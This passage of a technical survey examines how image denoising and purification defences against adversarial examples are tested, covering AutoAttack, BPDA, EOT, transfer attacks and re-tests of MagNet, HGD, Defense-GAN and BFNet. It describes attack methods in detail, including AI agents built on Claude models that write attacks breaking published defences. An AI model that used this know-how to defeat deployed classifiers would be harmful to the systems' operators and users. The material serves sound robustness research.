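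*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the public leaderboard for adversarially trained models, accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop when classifying. These rules exclude rounding filters, random denoisers and most purifiers, so AutoAttack scores for such systems are not comparable with those on the leaderboard.

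AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness even of models that meet the rules. One model on RobustBench adds a step to the CIFAR-10 leader that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features, a kind of denoising inside the classifier. Under AutoAttack, the addition seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but Auto-PGD with BPDA reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below the model without the addition. A larger version of the classifier with the differential-equation layer had 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 66.58% for the model it was built on, but transferred attacks reduced it to 64.20%.

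### Warning signs

Some results are impossible if the attacks work properly, so they reveal a faulty test:

- **A one-step attack beats a many-step one.** Both search the same budget, and the many-step attack can search it more thoroughly. In the original tests of the purifier that fell from 51.0% to 3.7%, the one-step attack was often the stronger.
- **Accuracy stays well above zero at very large budgets.** With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an $l_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. No classifier can then get more than one class right, which is 10% of CIFAR-10. A higher accuracy at this budget means that the attack is missing changes that certainly exist.
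- **Attacks with less information do better.** An attacker with full knowledge can do everything that a less informed attacker can. If a black-box attack, which sees only the model's outputs, beats one that uses its gradients, the gradients are probably misleading. Similarly, an adaptive attack should never do worse than an oblivious one.

The last sign appeared in the original tests of two purifiers that Croce and colleagues examined. For one of them, plain PGD also reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did, to 64.6% rather than 67.8%, because AutoAttack had returned clean images. None of these signs measures how much of the robustness is real, and a weak attack may produce none of them.

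### One run, repeated tries and majority votes

If the denoiser is random, the measured robustness depends on how many times the test runs each attacked image. Suppose the classifier gets an attacked image wrong with probability 0.2 on each run, independently of the other runs. A test that runs the image once will count it as robust 80% of the time, but an attacker who submits it ten times will succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%.

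Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that a single run understates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit the same image. Worst-of-N accuracy instead counts an image as robust only if the classifier is correct in all N runs. The right N depends on how many attempts an attacker gets in practice. A login service can lock an account after ten attempts, but as Kassis and colleagues pointed out, someone trying to get past a spam filter can usually keep trying.

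The defender can instead take a majority vote over several runs. The table shows the effect of voting over eleven runs when errors are independent. A vote counts as wrong if more than half of the runs are wrong.

| Chance that one run errs | At least one error in ten runs | Majority of eleven runs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | below 0.01% |
| 20% | 89% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 99.4% | 25% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 75% |

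Voting over several runs helps when a single run is usually right but hurts when it is usually wrong. An attacker who knows about the vote has to push the error rate past one half, which is harder than causing a single error. Expectation over transformation (EOT) suits this task because it optimizes the attack against the average outcome over many runs. Voting also multiplies the computation for each classification by the number of runs.

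The choice of measure can greatly change the result. For one diffusion denoiser on CIFAR-10, Kassis and colleagues found that accuracy under the same type of attack was 17.2% by the worst of ten runs and 39.5% by majority vote. Clean accuracy should be measured in the same ways, since a random denoiser also causes occasional errors on clean images. For this denoiser, clean accuracy was 89.1% by the worst of ten runs and 91.0% by majority vote.

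Accuracy averaged over all images and runs is less informative. An average of 80% could mean that every image has a 20% chance of failing on each run. Worst-of-ten accuracy would then be 11%, while a majority vote over eleven runs would be right about 99% of the time. The same average could also mean that a fifth of the images always fail and the rest never fail, and then both measures would be 80%.

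### Union accuracy across threat models

Separate accuracies for each type of attack leave union accuracy largely undetermined. Suppose a classifier stays correct on 50 of 100 images under $l_\infty$ attack and on 60 under $l_2$ attack. If all 50 are among the 60, the union accuracy is 50%. If the two groups overlap as little as possible, they share only 10 images, and it is 10%. In general, for accuracies a and b and union accuracy U,

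$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)\ \le\ U\ \le\ \min(a,b)$$

A denoiser could raise accuracy under each of two attacks and still lower the union accuracy, which is the share of images classified correctly under both. For example, the two accuracies might rise from 50% and 60% to 55% and 65% while the union accuracy fell from 50% to 20%, because the attacks now succeeded on different images. Testers therefore have to record which images are classified correctly under each attack. With a random denoiser, they also need to fix the rule for a correct answer, such as a majority vote over eleven runs, before combining the results.

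### Why published adaptive attacks were too weak

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that developers tested almost no defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, aiming for a variety of ideas, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. One of the thirteen was ME-Net, an image-reconstruction filter.

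Tramèr and colleagues did this with existing techniques, and concluded that the earlier tests had failed because people had used those techniques badly. Developers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some left a preprocessing step out of the attack or stopped after too few iterations. Others maximised a loss that didn't track the attack's success, so even finding the highest loss might not have produced an adversarial example.

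The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with plain gradient descent on the full defence and adding complexity only if that fails. A simpler attack also worked better on one of the purifiers that Croce and colleagues later tested, which moves each image in whatever direction makes a trained detector less likely to detect an attack. The developers' adaptive attack maximised a combination of the classification loss and the detector's output, and did no better than an attack that ignored the purifier. Croce and colleagues dropped the detector term and attacked the final label using BPDA. Robust accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 56.0% under transferred attacks and 49.3% for the same classifier with no purifier.

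Weak attacks also cause problems during training, when a defender combines a new defence with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the added defence masks gradients, as a denoiser can, the attack used in training finds only weak perturbations, and the classifier never learns to withstand strong ones.

### Nine defences that adapt at test time

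Croce and colleagues studied nine defences that run an iterative procedure on each image they classify. Seven adjust the image before classification, so they are denoisers, and the other two adjust the network's internal activations. The attacker knew everything except the random numbers. For each defence, the study compared the accuracy reported in the original paper, the accuracy under a new adaptive attack, and the accuracy of the underlying classifier alone. The table gives the results for the seven denoisers on CIFAR-10, with an $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

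| What the denoiser does to the image | Originally reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the loss summed over all labels | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the first label chosen | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Lowers a detector's estimate of an attack | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores the similarity between altered copies | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
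| Makes altered copies get the same output | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Takes one step on a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Adds noise and follows a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The first four denoisers were placed in front of classifiers that were already robust. Three lowered robust accuracy and none improved it. Some of those losses are small enough to be chance, since a test on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points at these accuracies. But any bias in the comparison probably favours the denoisers, because a denoiser and classifier together are harder to attack than the classifier alone, and a better attack could only reduce their score.

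The last three were placed in front of classifiers with little or no robustness of their own. Only the generative model made a large difference, and its 33.7% was still far below what adversarial training could achieve at the time.

On a dataset of photographed house numbers, the detector-based denoiser seemed to help, raising robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, but the classifier it protected was unusually weak. Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% on the same data with standard adversarial training and no denoiser. They still considered test-time adaptation promising, partly because it has helped with natural problems such as noise and blur.

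### The baseline to beat

As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was a large adversarially trained network from 2024, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at the $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Its training data included 300 million synthetic images from a diffusion model. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported a higher AutoAttack accuracy of 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy, for a model that was not on the leaderboard. That model was also trained on images from a diffusion model.

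Generated images help because adversarial training overfits badly on small datasets. Wu and colleagues measured the effect by training one smaller network with different shares of generated images, drawn from a pool of 50 million. They tested robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
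| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 17 points, and clean accuracy rose as well. Training on generated images alone worked nearly as well as the best mixture.

A defender with a diffusion model can use it to clean images at test time or to generate training images beforehand. Generating training images adds no computation when classifying an image and leaves the gradients intact, so the system is easier to test. If a diffusion denoiser beats only a classifier trained without generated images, the advantage may come from what the diffusion model learned about images, which the classifier could also have gained by training on generated images.

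For ImageNet, Bunzel lists a RobustBench leader with 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy at an $l_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The true robust accuracy may be lower, because this figure comes from plain AutoAttack and the model suppresses internal variations in the same way as the CIFAR-10 model that dropped from 75.28% to 73.10%. Training at a much larger scale has given better results outside the leaderboard. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) used a dataset of about a billion images and raised the $l_\infty$ record by 11.4 points, to about 71%. The same model beat the $l_2$ record by 14.2 points and the $l_1$ record by 12.9.

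### Attacks written by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need careful tuning for each defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could do this work. They collected 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent received the code and had to produce adversarial versions of 1,000 images. It succeeded if it cut the defence's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

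The agents worked through the same steps as a human attacker. The agent that did best on the published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. It got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form, made 22 differentiable, got a one-step attack to work on 13 and broke 11 with PGD. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the right fix. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences, so untidy research code was a large part of the difficulty. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow.

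These results are a poor guide to current models. *Claudini* (2026), a paper on attacks against language models, reports that AI agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It recommends this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defence. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so developers of denoisers can easily afford to add such a search to their own attacks.

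### The minimum set of tests

Croce and colleagues end their study with recommendations for testing defences that adapt at test time. Together with the other measures described here, they suggest the following minimum for a claim that a denoiser adds robustness to an adversarially trained classifier:

1. Test the same classifier with and without the denoiser. Include a plain adversarially trained classifier with comparable size and training data, counting any data used to train the denoiser.
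2. Attack the whole composite with Auto-PGD, using several losses and restarts. Use exact gradients where they exist, and try more than one BPDA substitute where they don't.
3. For a random denoiser, increase the number of EOT runs until robust accuracy stops falling. Do the same with the number of attack steps for every denoiser.
4. Transfer attacks from the classifier alone and from other robust models, passing on the highest-loss images even when they failed to fool the first model.
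5. Run Square and RayS, and run the full AutoAttack if the composite is deterministic and has useful gradients.
6. Plot robust accuracy against the budget until it reaches zero, and investigate any case in which a weaker attack beats a stronger one.
7. For a random denoiser, report worst-of-N and majority-vote accuracy, with clean accuracy under the same rules.
8. Repeat the attacks for every threat model in the claim, including at least one that played no part in training, and report union accuracy from image-by-image results.

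## Tests with attackers who cannot see the denoiser

The early evidence for denoising came largely from oblivious attacks, which test only whether a change that fools the classifier alone still fools it after denoising. Often it doesn't, because these attacks can be fragile. The Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the most powerful in 2017, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. At its lowest confidence setting, it stops just past the boundary between two classes, so a slight disturbance can move the image back across. *APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) stored its attacked images as floating-point numbers because rounding the pixels to the usual 256 levels seriously degraded them.

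### Four early denoisers

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) used autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input from a simplified internal representation. They trained the autoencoders only on clean images, to minimise the average squared difference between input and output. An autoencoder trained this way should reproduce a clean image almost exactly and move an attacked one towards the clean images it resembles.

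MagNet is designed to catch images with large adversarial changes and remove small changes from the rest, using autoencoders for both. A detector rejects an image if the autoencoder's output differs too much from the original input. On CIFAR-10, other detectors also reject an image if passing it through the autoencoder changes the classifier's probabilities too much. A reformer then passes the remaining images through an autoencoder before classification.

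In MagNet's main tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not the autoencoders. Under a Carlini–Wagner $l_2$ attack, MagNet raised accuracy from 0% to 99.5% on handwritten digits and from 0% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 and 3.8 points respectively. The accuracies under attack include rejected images as successes, so they are not robust accuracies in the usual sense. Some of the other attacks were very weak, and one left the undefended digit classifier with 96.8% accuracy. According to *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018), MagNet did less well against an $l_1$ attack, even when the attacker was unaware of it. Training without adversarial examples therefore did not make MagNet equally effective against every kind of change.

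APE-GAN is a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator learns to turn an attacked image back into the clean one, while the discriminator learns to tell the generator's outputs from real clean images. Shen and colleagues trained APE-GAN only on one-step attacks. Under the Carlini–Wagner $l_2$ attack, it raised accuracy from 0% to 98.5% on handwritten digits, from 0% to 69.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.3% to 73.9% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 classifier got only 79.8% of clean images right, so APE-GAN recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attack. Shen and colleagues called these attacks white-box because the attacker had full access to the classifier, but the attacks did not take APE-GAN into account.

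In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first trained a network to make attacked ImageNet pictures match the clean ones pixel by pixel. At a budget of 16/255, this denoiser removed more than half of the pixel error, but the classifier's accuracy was 13.8%, compared with 14.4% without the denoiser. The classifier's layers had amplified the small errors that remained. This finding led to the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD).

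They therefore changed the training loss. For a clean image x and an attacked version x′, HGD minimises

$$\left\|f_l(g(x')) - f_l(x)\right\|_1$$

where $f_l$ is the output of one of the classifier's last layers. The classifier stays frozen, and the denoiser learns to make its late-layer outputs match those for the clean image. The training set held 210,000 attacked images, made from 30,000 clean ones by attacks of one to eight steps on three ordinary classifiers. Accuracy at 16/255 rose to 69.2%, compared with 58.0% for an adversarially trained classifier. At 4/255 it was 75.2%, almost as high as the 76.2% on clean images. The new loss did not make HGD better at restoring pictures. Its outputs were further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked images were, because it added changes of its own that pushed the classifier towards the right label.

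A version of HGD placed in front of four classifiers won a 2017 competition, beating 106 other teams on a common pool of attacks. Liao and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the attacks they called white-box were oblivious.

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, did try to test an informed attacker. They trained a generator G on clean images to turn a short list of numbers z into a picture. To clean an image x, their system searches for the z that minimises

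$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

and classifies G(z) instead of x. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points. If G can produce only realistic digits, the classifier should never receive the attacker's changes. Accuracy on handwritten digits was between 91.6% and 98.9% under attacks from someone who knew the whole system, including the random starting points. However, Samangouei and colleagues attributed this partly to the difficulty of computing gradients through the search, which is the usual sign of gradient masking.

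### What happened when the attacker had the denoiser

HGD was the easiest to attack because it is differentiable and uses no randomness. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. At 4/255, this reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0%, and the attack could produce any wrong label they chose. They also used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 0% for Pixel Deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the result.

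In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked APE-GAN by including its generator in the loss. The attack always succeeded, and the generator increased the attacked images' distance from the clean images by about a third.

Defense-GAN did better. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes an attack that avoids differentiating through Defense-GAN's search by considering only images that the generator can produce. A perfect search would return any such image unchanged, even one that the classifier gets wrong, so accuracy against this attack would be 0%. The real search is imperfect, so the attack does not always succeed, and measured accuracy was 55%. Part of the remaining protection therefore comes from the denoiser not working as intended, and a better search could remove it.

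The table compares the original results with the re-tests. MagNet appears here too, although its attacker had only home-made copies of the autoencoders.

| Denoiser | Images | Original accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 0% |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 69.5% | 0% |
| HGD | ImageNet | 75.2% | 0% |
| Defense-GAN | Handwritten digits | 91.6–98.9% | 55% |

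Only the HGD results use the same fixed budget with and without the denoiser. The attacks on MagNet and APE-GAN searched for the smallest successful change, so the denoiser's effect is measured by how much larger that change had to be. On CIFAR-10, the average $l_2$ length of the change rose from 0.30 to 0.45 for MagNet and from 0.43 to 0.72 for APE-GAN. These denoisers made attacks somewhat harder, but the average change needed to defeat MagNet was still within the customary $l_2$ budget of 0.5.

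*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the original claim that HGD improves robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks, although Athalye and Carlini had reduced its accuracy to zero seven years earlier.

### Can a defender keep the denoiser secret?

Meng and Chen knew that MagNet failed against a fully informed attacker, and proposed a defence modelled on cryptography. The defender trains many autoencoders and picks one at random for each image, like a secret key. The attacker may know how the defender trained the autoencoders, but not their parameters or which one will process the image.

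The test used eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10, with the detectors removed. Accuracy was essentially zero when the attacker and defender used the same autoencoder, and above 90% when they used different ones. When the defender picked one at random, accuracy was about 81%, roughly what one would expect if the attack worked only when the attacker happened to choose the right autoencoder, one time in eight.

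But each attack in this test had to fool only one autoencoder, and stopped as soon as it did. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own, all different from the defender's, and searched for changes that fooled the classifier behind all of them at once. They also required each image to cross the class boundary by a small margin, and made their copies of the detectors stricter than the real ones. Without access to the parameters of the defender's MagNet, they defeated it 99% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% on CIFAR-10. The comparison with keys failed because a change that worked on many autoencoders usually worked on the next one too.

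An attacker who can send queries may not even need to know what kind of denoiser is in use. Mahmood, van Dijk and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defences, several of which transform the input. Their attacker had some or all of the training images and could ask the defended system for labels. The attack had three steps:

1. Send the training images to the defended system and record its labels.
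2. Train a substitute classifier on those labels, so that it imitates the denoiser and classifier together.
3. Compute adversarial examples on the substitute and send them to the real system.

Seven of the nine defences improved on an undefended network by less than 25%. These results depend on the query limit and how much data the attacker has, neither of which is a property of the denoiser.

### One public purifier against eight private ones

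Modern purifiers are much stronger than MagNet, so its failure might not apply to them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether an attack computed on one purifier also works on others. The attacker had a diffusion purifier that removes noise in three steps, so its gradients take little computation. The attack used 40 steps of PGD with five EOT runs per step and took about 2.3 minutes per image. The attacker then submitted each image to eight other purifiers, without querying them first, using their gradients or adjusting the image further.

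The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at an $l_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The first column of results is for an oblivious attacker. The other two columns are for attackers who computed their changes through a simple averaging filter or the public diffusion purifier.

| Defender's purifier | Classifier alone | Through averaging filter | Through diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 31.4% | 100.0% | 94.2% |
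| Added noise and Gaussian blur | 32.8% | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 44.4% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 9.8% | 69.6% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |

The last five are diffusion purifiers. An oblivious test would suggest that four of them protect the classifier almost completely, but the attack through another diffusion purifier succeeded more than half the time against all five. That attack's headline average success rate is 80.4%, which includes the classifier with no purifier. For the eight purifiers alone, the average is 79.5%, compared with 16.5% for the oblivious attack.

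The success of an attack depended heavily on which purifier the attacker practised on. Attacks computed through the averaging filter rarely defeated the stronger diffusion purifiers, while those computed through the diffusion purifier worked well even against filters and JPEG. An attacker who doesn't know which purifier the defender uses can therefore practise on a strong one. Switching at random among these eight purifiers would not help the defender much, since the same images defeat most of them.

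Wang and colleagues used the small budget because a change of 16/255, common in earlier transfer tests, can damage a picture enough to cause errors in any system. At that budget their attack succeeded every time. They meant to use only images that every system classified correctly before the attack. But they report clean accuracies of 87.0% to 97.8% with the purifiers, so purification alone may have caused some of the errors counted as successes. This could explain at most 13 percentage points for the averaging filter and about 5 for DiffPure, far less than the effect they found.

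A larger limitation is that all the systems used the same classifier, an ordinary ResNet-50, and the attacker had an exact copy of it. Wang and colleagues argue that this alone does not explain the results, because attacks through the averaging filter also used that classifier and mostly failed against diffusion purifiers. That is a good reason to think the purifiers share weaknesses, but it doesn't show that the attack would work if the classifier were private too.

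The study's tests without purifiers suggest that keeping the classifier private could make a big difference. PGD attacks computed on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three classifiers with other architectures only 2.8% of the time at 4/255, and the most successful of seven attack methods fooled them 14.3% of the time. Attacks computed on one of four adversarially trained classifiers fooled the others 5.8% of the time on average, but fooled the classifier they were computed on 14.2% to 42.0% of the time. The study did not test purifiers in front of adversarially trained classifiers, so the 80.4% figure is weak evidence of how that combination would perform.

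### What an oblivious result is worth

Athalye and Carlini write that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful". Carlini and Wagner had introduced the term "oblivious" to describe an extremely weak attacker and to show that some defences failed even against such an attacker.

That judgement is right for many systems. If the denoiser is a standard filter, a published model or part of an app that users can download, an attacker can obtain it, so only tests on the full system count. HGD lost 75 points in such a test.

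A company that runs its classifier on its own servers can keep the parameters private, so a test with a fully informed attacker may be too pessimistic. But an oblivious attack is still the wrong test, because it assumes that the attacker won't try to imitate the system. Carlini and Wagner recommend computing attacks on a separately trained copy of the defence. Based on the 2026 results, that copy should contain a strong purifier, since attacks computed on a weak one would have made DiffPure look about as safe as the oblivious test did. If the classifier is also private, the tester should train a separate copy of the classifier too, and allow the attack as many queries as a real user could send.

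Secrecy is also hard to restore after a leak. A retrained denoiser may fail on the same images as the leaked one, as MagNet's autoencoders did, whereas a new cryptographic key makes the old one useless.

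## Adversarial training with a filter built into the classifier

Most early denoisers processed inputs for a classifier trained without them, and an attacker could defeat them by including the denoiser in the attack. A filter can instead be the classifier's first layer during adversarial training. In 2018, Ratzlaff and Li built such a system, BFNet, using the bilateral filter.

### How the bilateral filter works

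For each pixel p of an image I, the filter takes a weighted average over a small window Ω centred on p:

$$I_{\text{filtered}}(p) = \frac{1}{W_p}\sum_{q\in\Omega} G_s(\|p-q\|)\,G_r(\|I_p-I_q\|)\,I_q$$

Both weights follow a bell curve, $G_s(d)=\exp(-d^2/2\sigma_s^2)$ and $G_r(d)=\exp(-d^2/2\sigma_r^2)$. The first falls as the distance between two pixels grows, and the second falls as the difference between their colours grows. $W_p$ is the sum of all the weights in the window.

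Suppose grey values run from −1 to 1, the window is three pixels wide, and both σ's are 0.5. In a flat area, the centre pixel has a weight of 1, each pixel directly beside it about 0.135, and each diagonal one about 0.018. If an attacker raises only the centre pixel by 0.1, the filter reduces the change to 0.062, removing about 38% of it. In a checkerboard pattern of +0.1 and −0.1, the filter shrinks each change to 0.036. At an edge where a neighbour differs by 1, that neighbour's weight drops from 0.135 to 0.018, so the edge stays sharp.

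However, if the attacker raises all nine pixels by 0.1, the filter removes none of the change. The averaging filter in the two-pixel example also fails to remove an attack that changes both pixels equally.

### Recovery from oblivious attacks

Ratzlaff and Li first attacked three ImageNet classifiers without a filter, then filtered the attacked images, adjusting the filter by hand for each one. Small windows of three to five pixels were enough for iterative attacks such as Carlini–Wagner, which make very small changes. One-step attacks, which change every pixel by the same amount, needed a window of seven pixels and a larger σ_s. After filtering, the classifiers gave between 94.2% and 99.2% of the images the same label they had given the clean originals, depending on the classifier and the attack.

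In practice, a defender couldn't adjust the filter until the original label returns, because they wouldn't know that label. The recovery rates show only that some filter setting usually restores it.

To choose settings automatically, Ratzlaff and Li trained a small network that predicts the window size and both σ's from the image and a map of its edges. Putting this network in front of the Inception V3 classifier raised accuracy under PGD from 0.2% to 71.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.8% to 71.7%. Accuracy under two other attacks was 63.1% and 64.2%. The training images came from the same kinds of attack as the test images, and the attacker was again oblivious. BFNet does not use this network.

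### The filter as a trainable layer

A filter inside a network has to be fast and differentiable. Computing the bilateral filter directly takes time proportional to the square of the number of pixels. BFNet instead uses the permutohedral lattice, which takes time proportional to the number of pixels. This method is also fully differentiable, so training can adjust σ_s and σ_r along with the classifier's weights, and an attacker can compute exact gradients through the filter.

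Ratzlaff and Li print BFNet's min-max problem as

$$\min_\theta f(BF(x)) \quad\text{where}\quad f(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\delta L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Read literally, this puts the steps in the wrong order. Replacing x with BF(x) gives a loss of L(θ, BF(x) + δ, y), in which the defender filters a clean image and the attacker then changes the result. The filter would never act on the attack. But BFNet filters every input it receives, and Ratzlaff and Li attacked it by computing gradients through the filter, so the intended problem must be

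$$\min_{\theta,\,\sigma_s,\,\sigma_r}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(BF(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\right]$$

This is the general min-max problem for a composite model, with the bilateral filter as the denoiser. Training can switch the filter off by moving σ_s towards zero, which makes the neighbours' weights vanish so that the filter returns the image unchanged. Ratzlaff and Li did not report the final values of σ_s and σ_r, so it is unclear how much filtering the trained BFNet did.

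### Informed attacks on ImageNet

Adversarial training on ImageNet took too much computation for Ratzlaff and Li, so they put the filter in front of existing classifiers and attacked the combination. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against Inception V3. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 0.1 is about 13/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

| $l_\infty$ budget | One-step attack, no filter | One-step attack, BFNet | Ten-step attack, BFNet |
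|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.2% | 30.2% | 21.0% |
| 0.3 | 93.2% | 46.6% | 42.2% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 63.2% | 52.4% |
| 0.75 | 100.0% | 90.8% | 53.4% |
| 1.0 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 70.8% |

The filter seems to cut the one-step attack's success by half or more at the smaller budgets. But the one-step attack beat the ten-step attack at every budget, which is a warning sign of a faulty test. The ten-step attack also failed on 29% of images at a budget of 1.0, even though that budget is large enough to turn every image mid-grey. The published figures for this attack without a filter are doubtful too, because the same six numbers appear for the one-step attack on a different network.

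Ratzlaff and Li also used two attacks that search for the smallest successful change. Against the plain Inception V3, the changes had an average $l_2$ length of 0.43 for DeepFool and 0.67 for L-BFGS. Against BFNet, the averages were 148 and 91. Ratzlaff and Li took the roughly 345-fold increase for DeepFool as evidence of a very robust model. However, DeepFool found smaller changes than L-BFGS against the plain model, while its changes against BFNet were 64% longer than those from L-BFGS. DeepFool therefore missed much smaller changes that would have succeeded against BFNet, and a better attack might have found smaller ones than L-BFGS did.

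### BFNet after adversarial training

Ratzlaff and Li combined the filter with adversarial training on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They compared BFNet with the adversarially trained models of Mądry and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 budget was 8/255, and the PGD attack took 20 steps.

| Model | Training attack | Clean | One-step attack | PGD | PGD with Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
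| *Handwritten digits* | | | | | |
| BFNet | PGD | 99.0% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| BFNet | One-step | 99.0% | 98.1% | 36.4% | 88.2% |
| Mądry and colleagues | PGD | 98.8% | 95.6% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| *CIFAR-10* | | | | | |
| BFNet | PGD | 87.1% | 55.2% | 50.4% | – |
| Mądry and colleagues | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.6% | – |
| BFNet, smaller network | PGD | 73.1% | 64.5% | 38.1% | – |
| BFNet, smaller network | One-step | 76.5% | 70.6% | 12.2% | – |

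On the digits, the PGD-trained BFNet and the model of Mądry and colleagues, which has no filter, both have 93.2% accuracy under the attack that works best against each. BFNet leads by almost five points under PGD, with 98.0% accuracy. But its accuracy was only 95.5% under the one-step attack, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 2.5% of the digits. Changing the loss reduced BFNet's accuracy to 93.2%.

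The CIFAR-10 result is more promising. PGD was stronger than the one-step attack, as it should be, and BFNet's lead of 4.8 points under PGD is too large to be chance in the choice of test images. However, Ratzlaff and Li compared BFNet with a published figure instead of training the same network with the same code and no filter, so differences in training could explain some or all of the lead. BFNet was also slightly worse under the one-step attack, at 55.2% compared with 56.1%. An improvement only under the iterative attack could come from a filter that makes gradients harder to follow. AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients, could have tested this, but it did not exist in 2018.

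Ratzlaff and Li also concluded from the digit results that training on one strong attack protects BFNet from others. This is true only in a narrow sense, because the one-step attack, PGD, and PGD with another loss all search for the same kind of change to the pixels. They did not test the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models against $l_2$ or $l_1$ attacks, although the two-pixel example suggests that a smoothing filter should help most against these attacks.

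The two models trained on one-step attacks show how much the training attack matters. Even with the filter, the smaller CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 70.6% under the one-step attack to 12.2% under PGD.

### Bilateral filtering in 2026

Nobody seems to have re-tested BFNet. The closest later evidence is in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026), where Stalder, Grewe and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a bilateral filter, with random Gaussian noise, and with both. Their first tests used no adversarial training.

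| Preprocessing | Clean | $l_\infty$ attack | $l_\infty$ attack with EOT | $l_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% |

The filter alone gave almost no protection against $l_\infty$ attacks at about 8/255 but helped a little against $l_2$ attacks with a limit of 0.51, as the two-pixel example predicts for smoothing. Under a Carlini–Wagner attack with a larger limit, the filter made no real difference (0.5%, compared with 0.6% without it).

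Under $l_\infty$ attack, noise and filtering together improved accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains. Stalder and colleagues explain this by the shape of the region in which the classifier is wrong. A filter pulls an attacked image back towards the original, so it fails if the region comes close to the original. Noise moves the image in a random direction, so it works if the region is a thin thread and fails if it is a large ball. An attacker would need a region where both fail. However, the combination's accuracy under $l_\infty$ attack fell by about half when the attacker used EOT to average over the noise.

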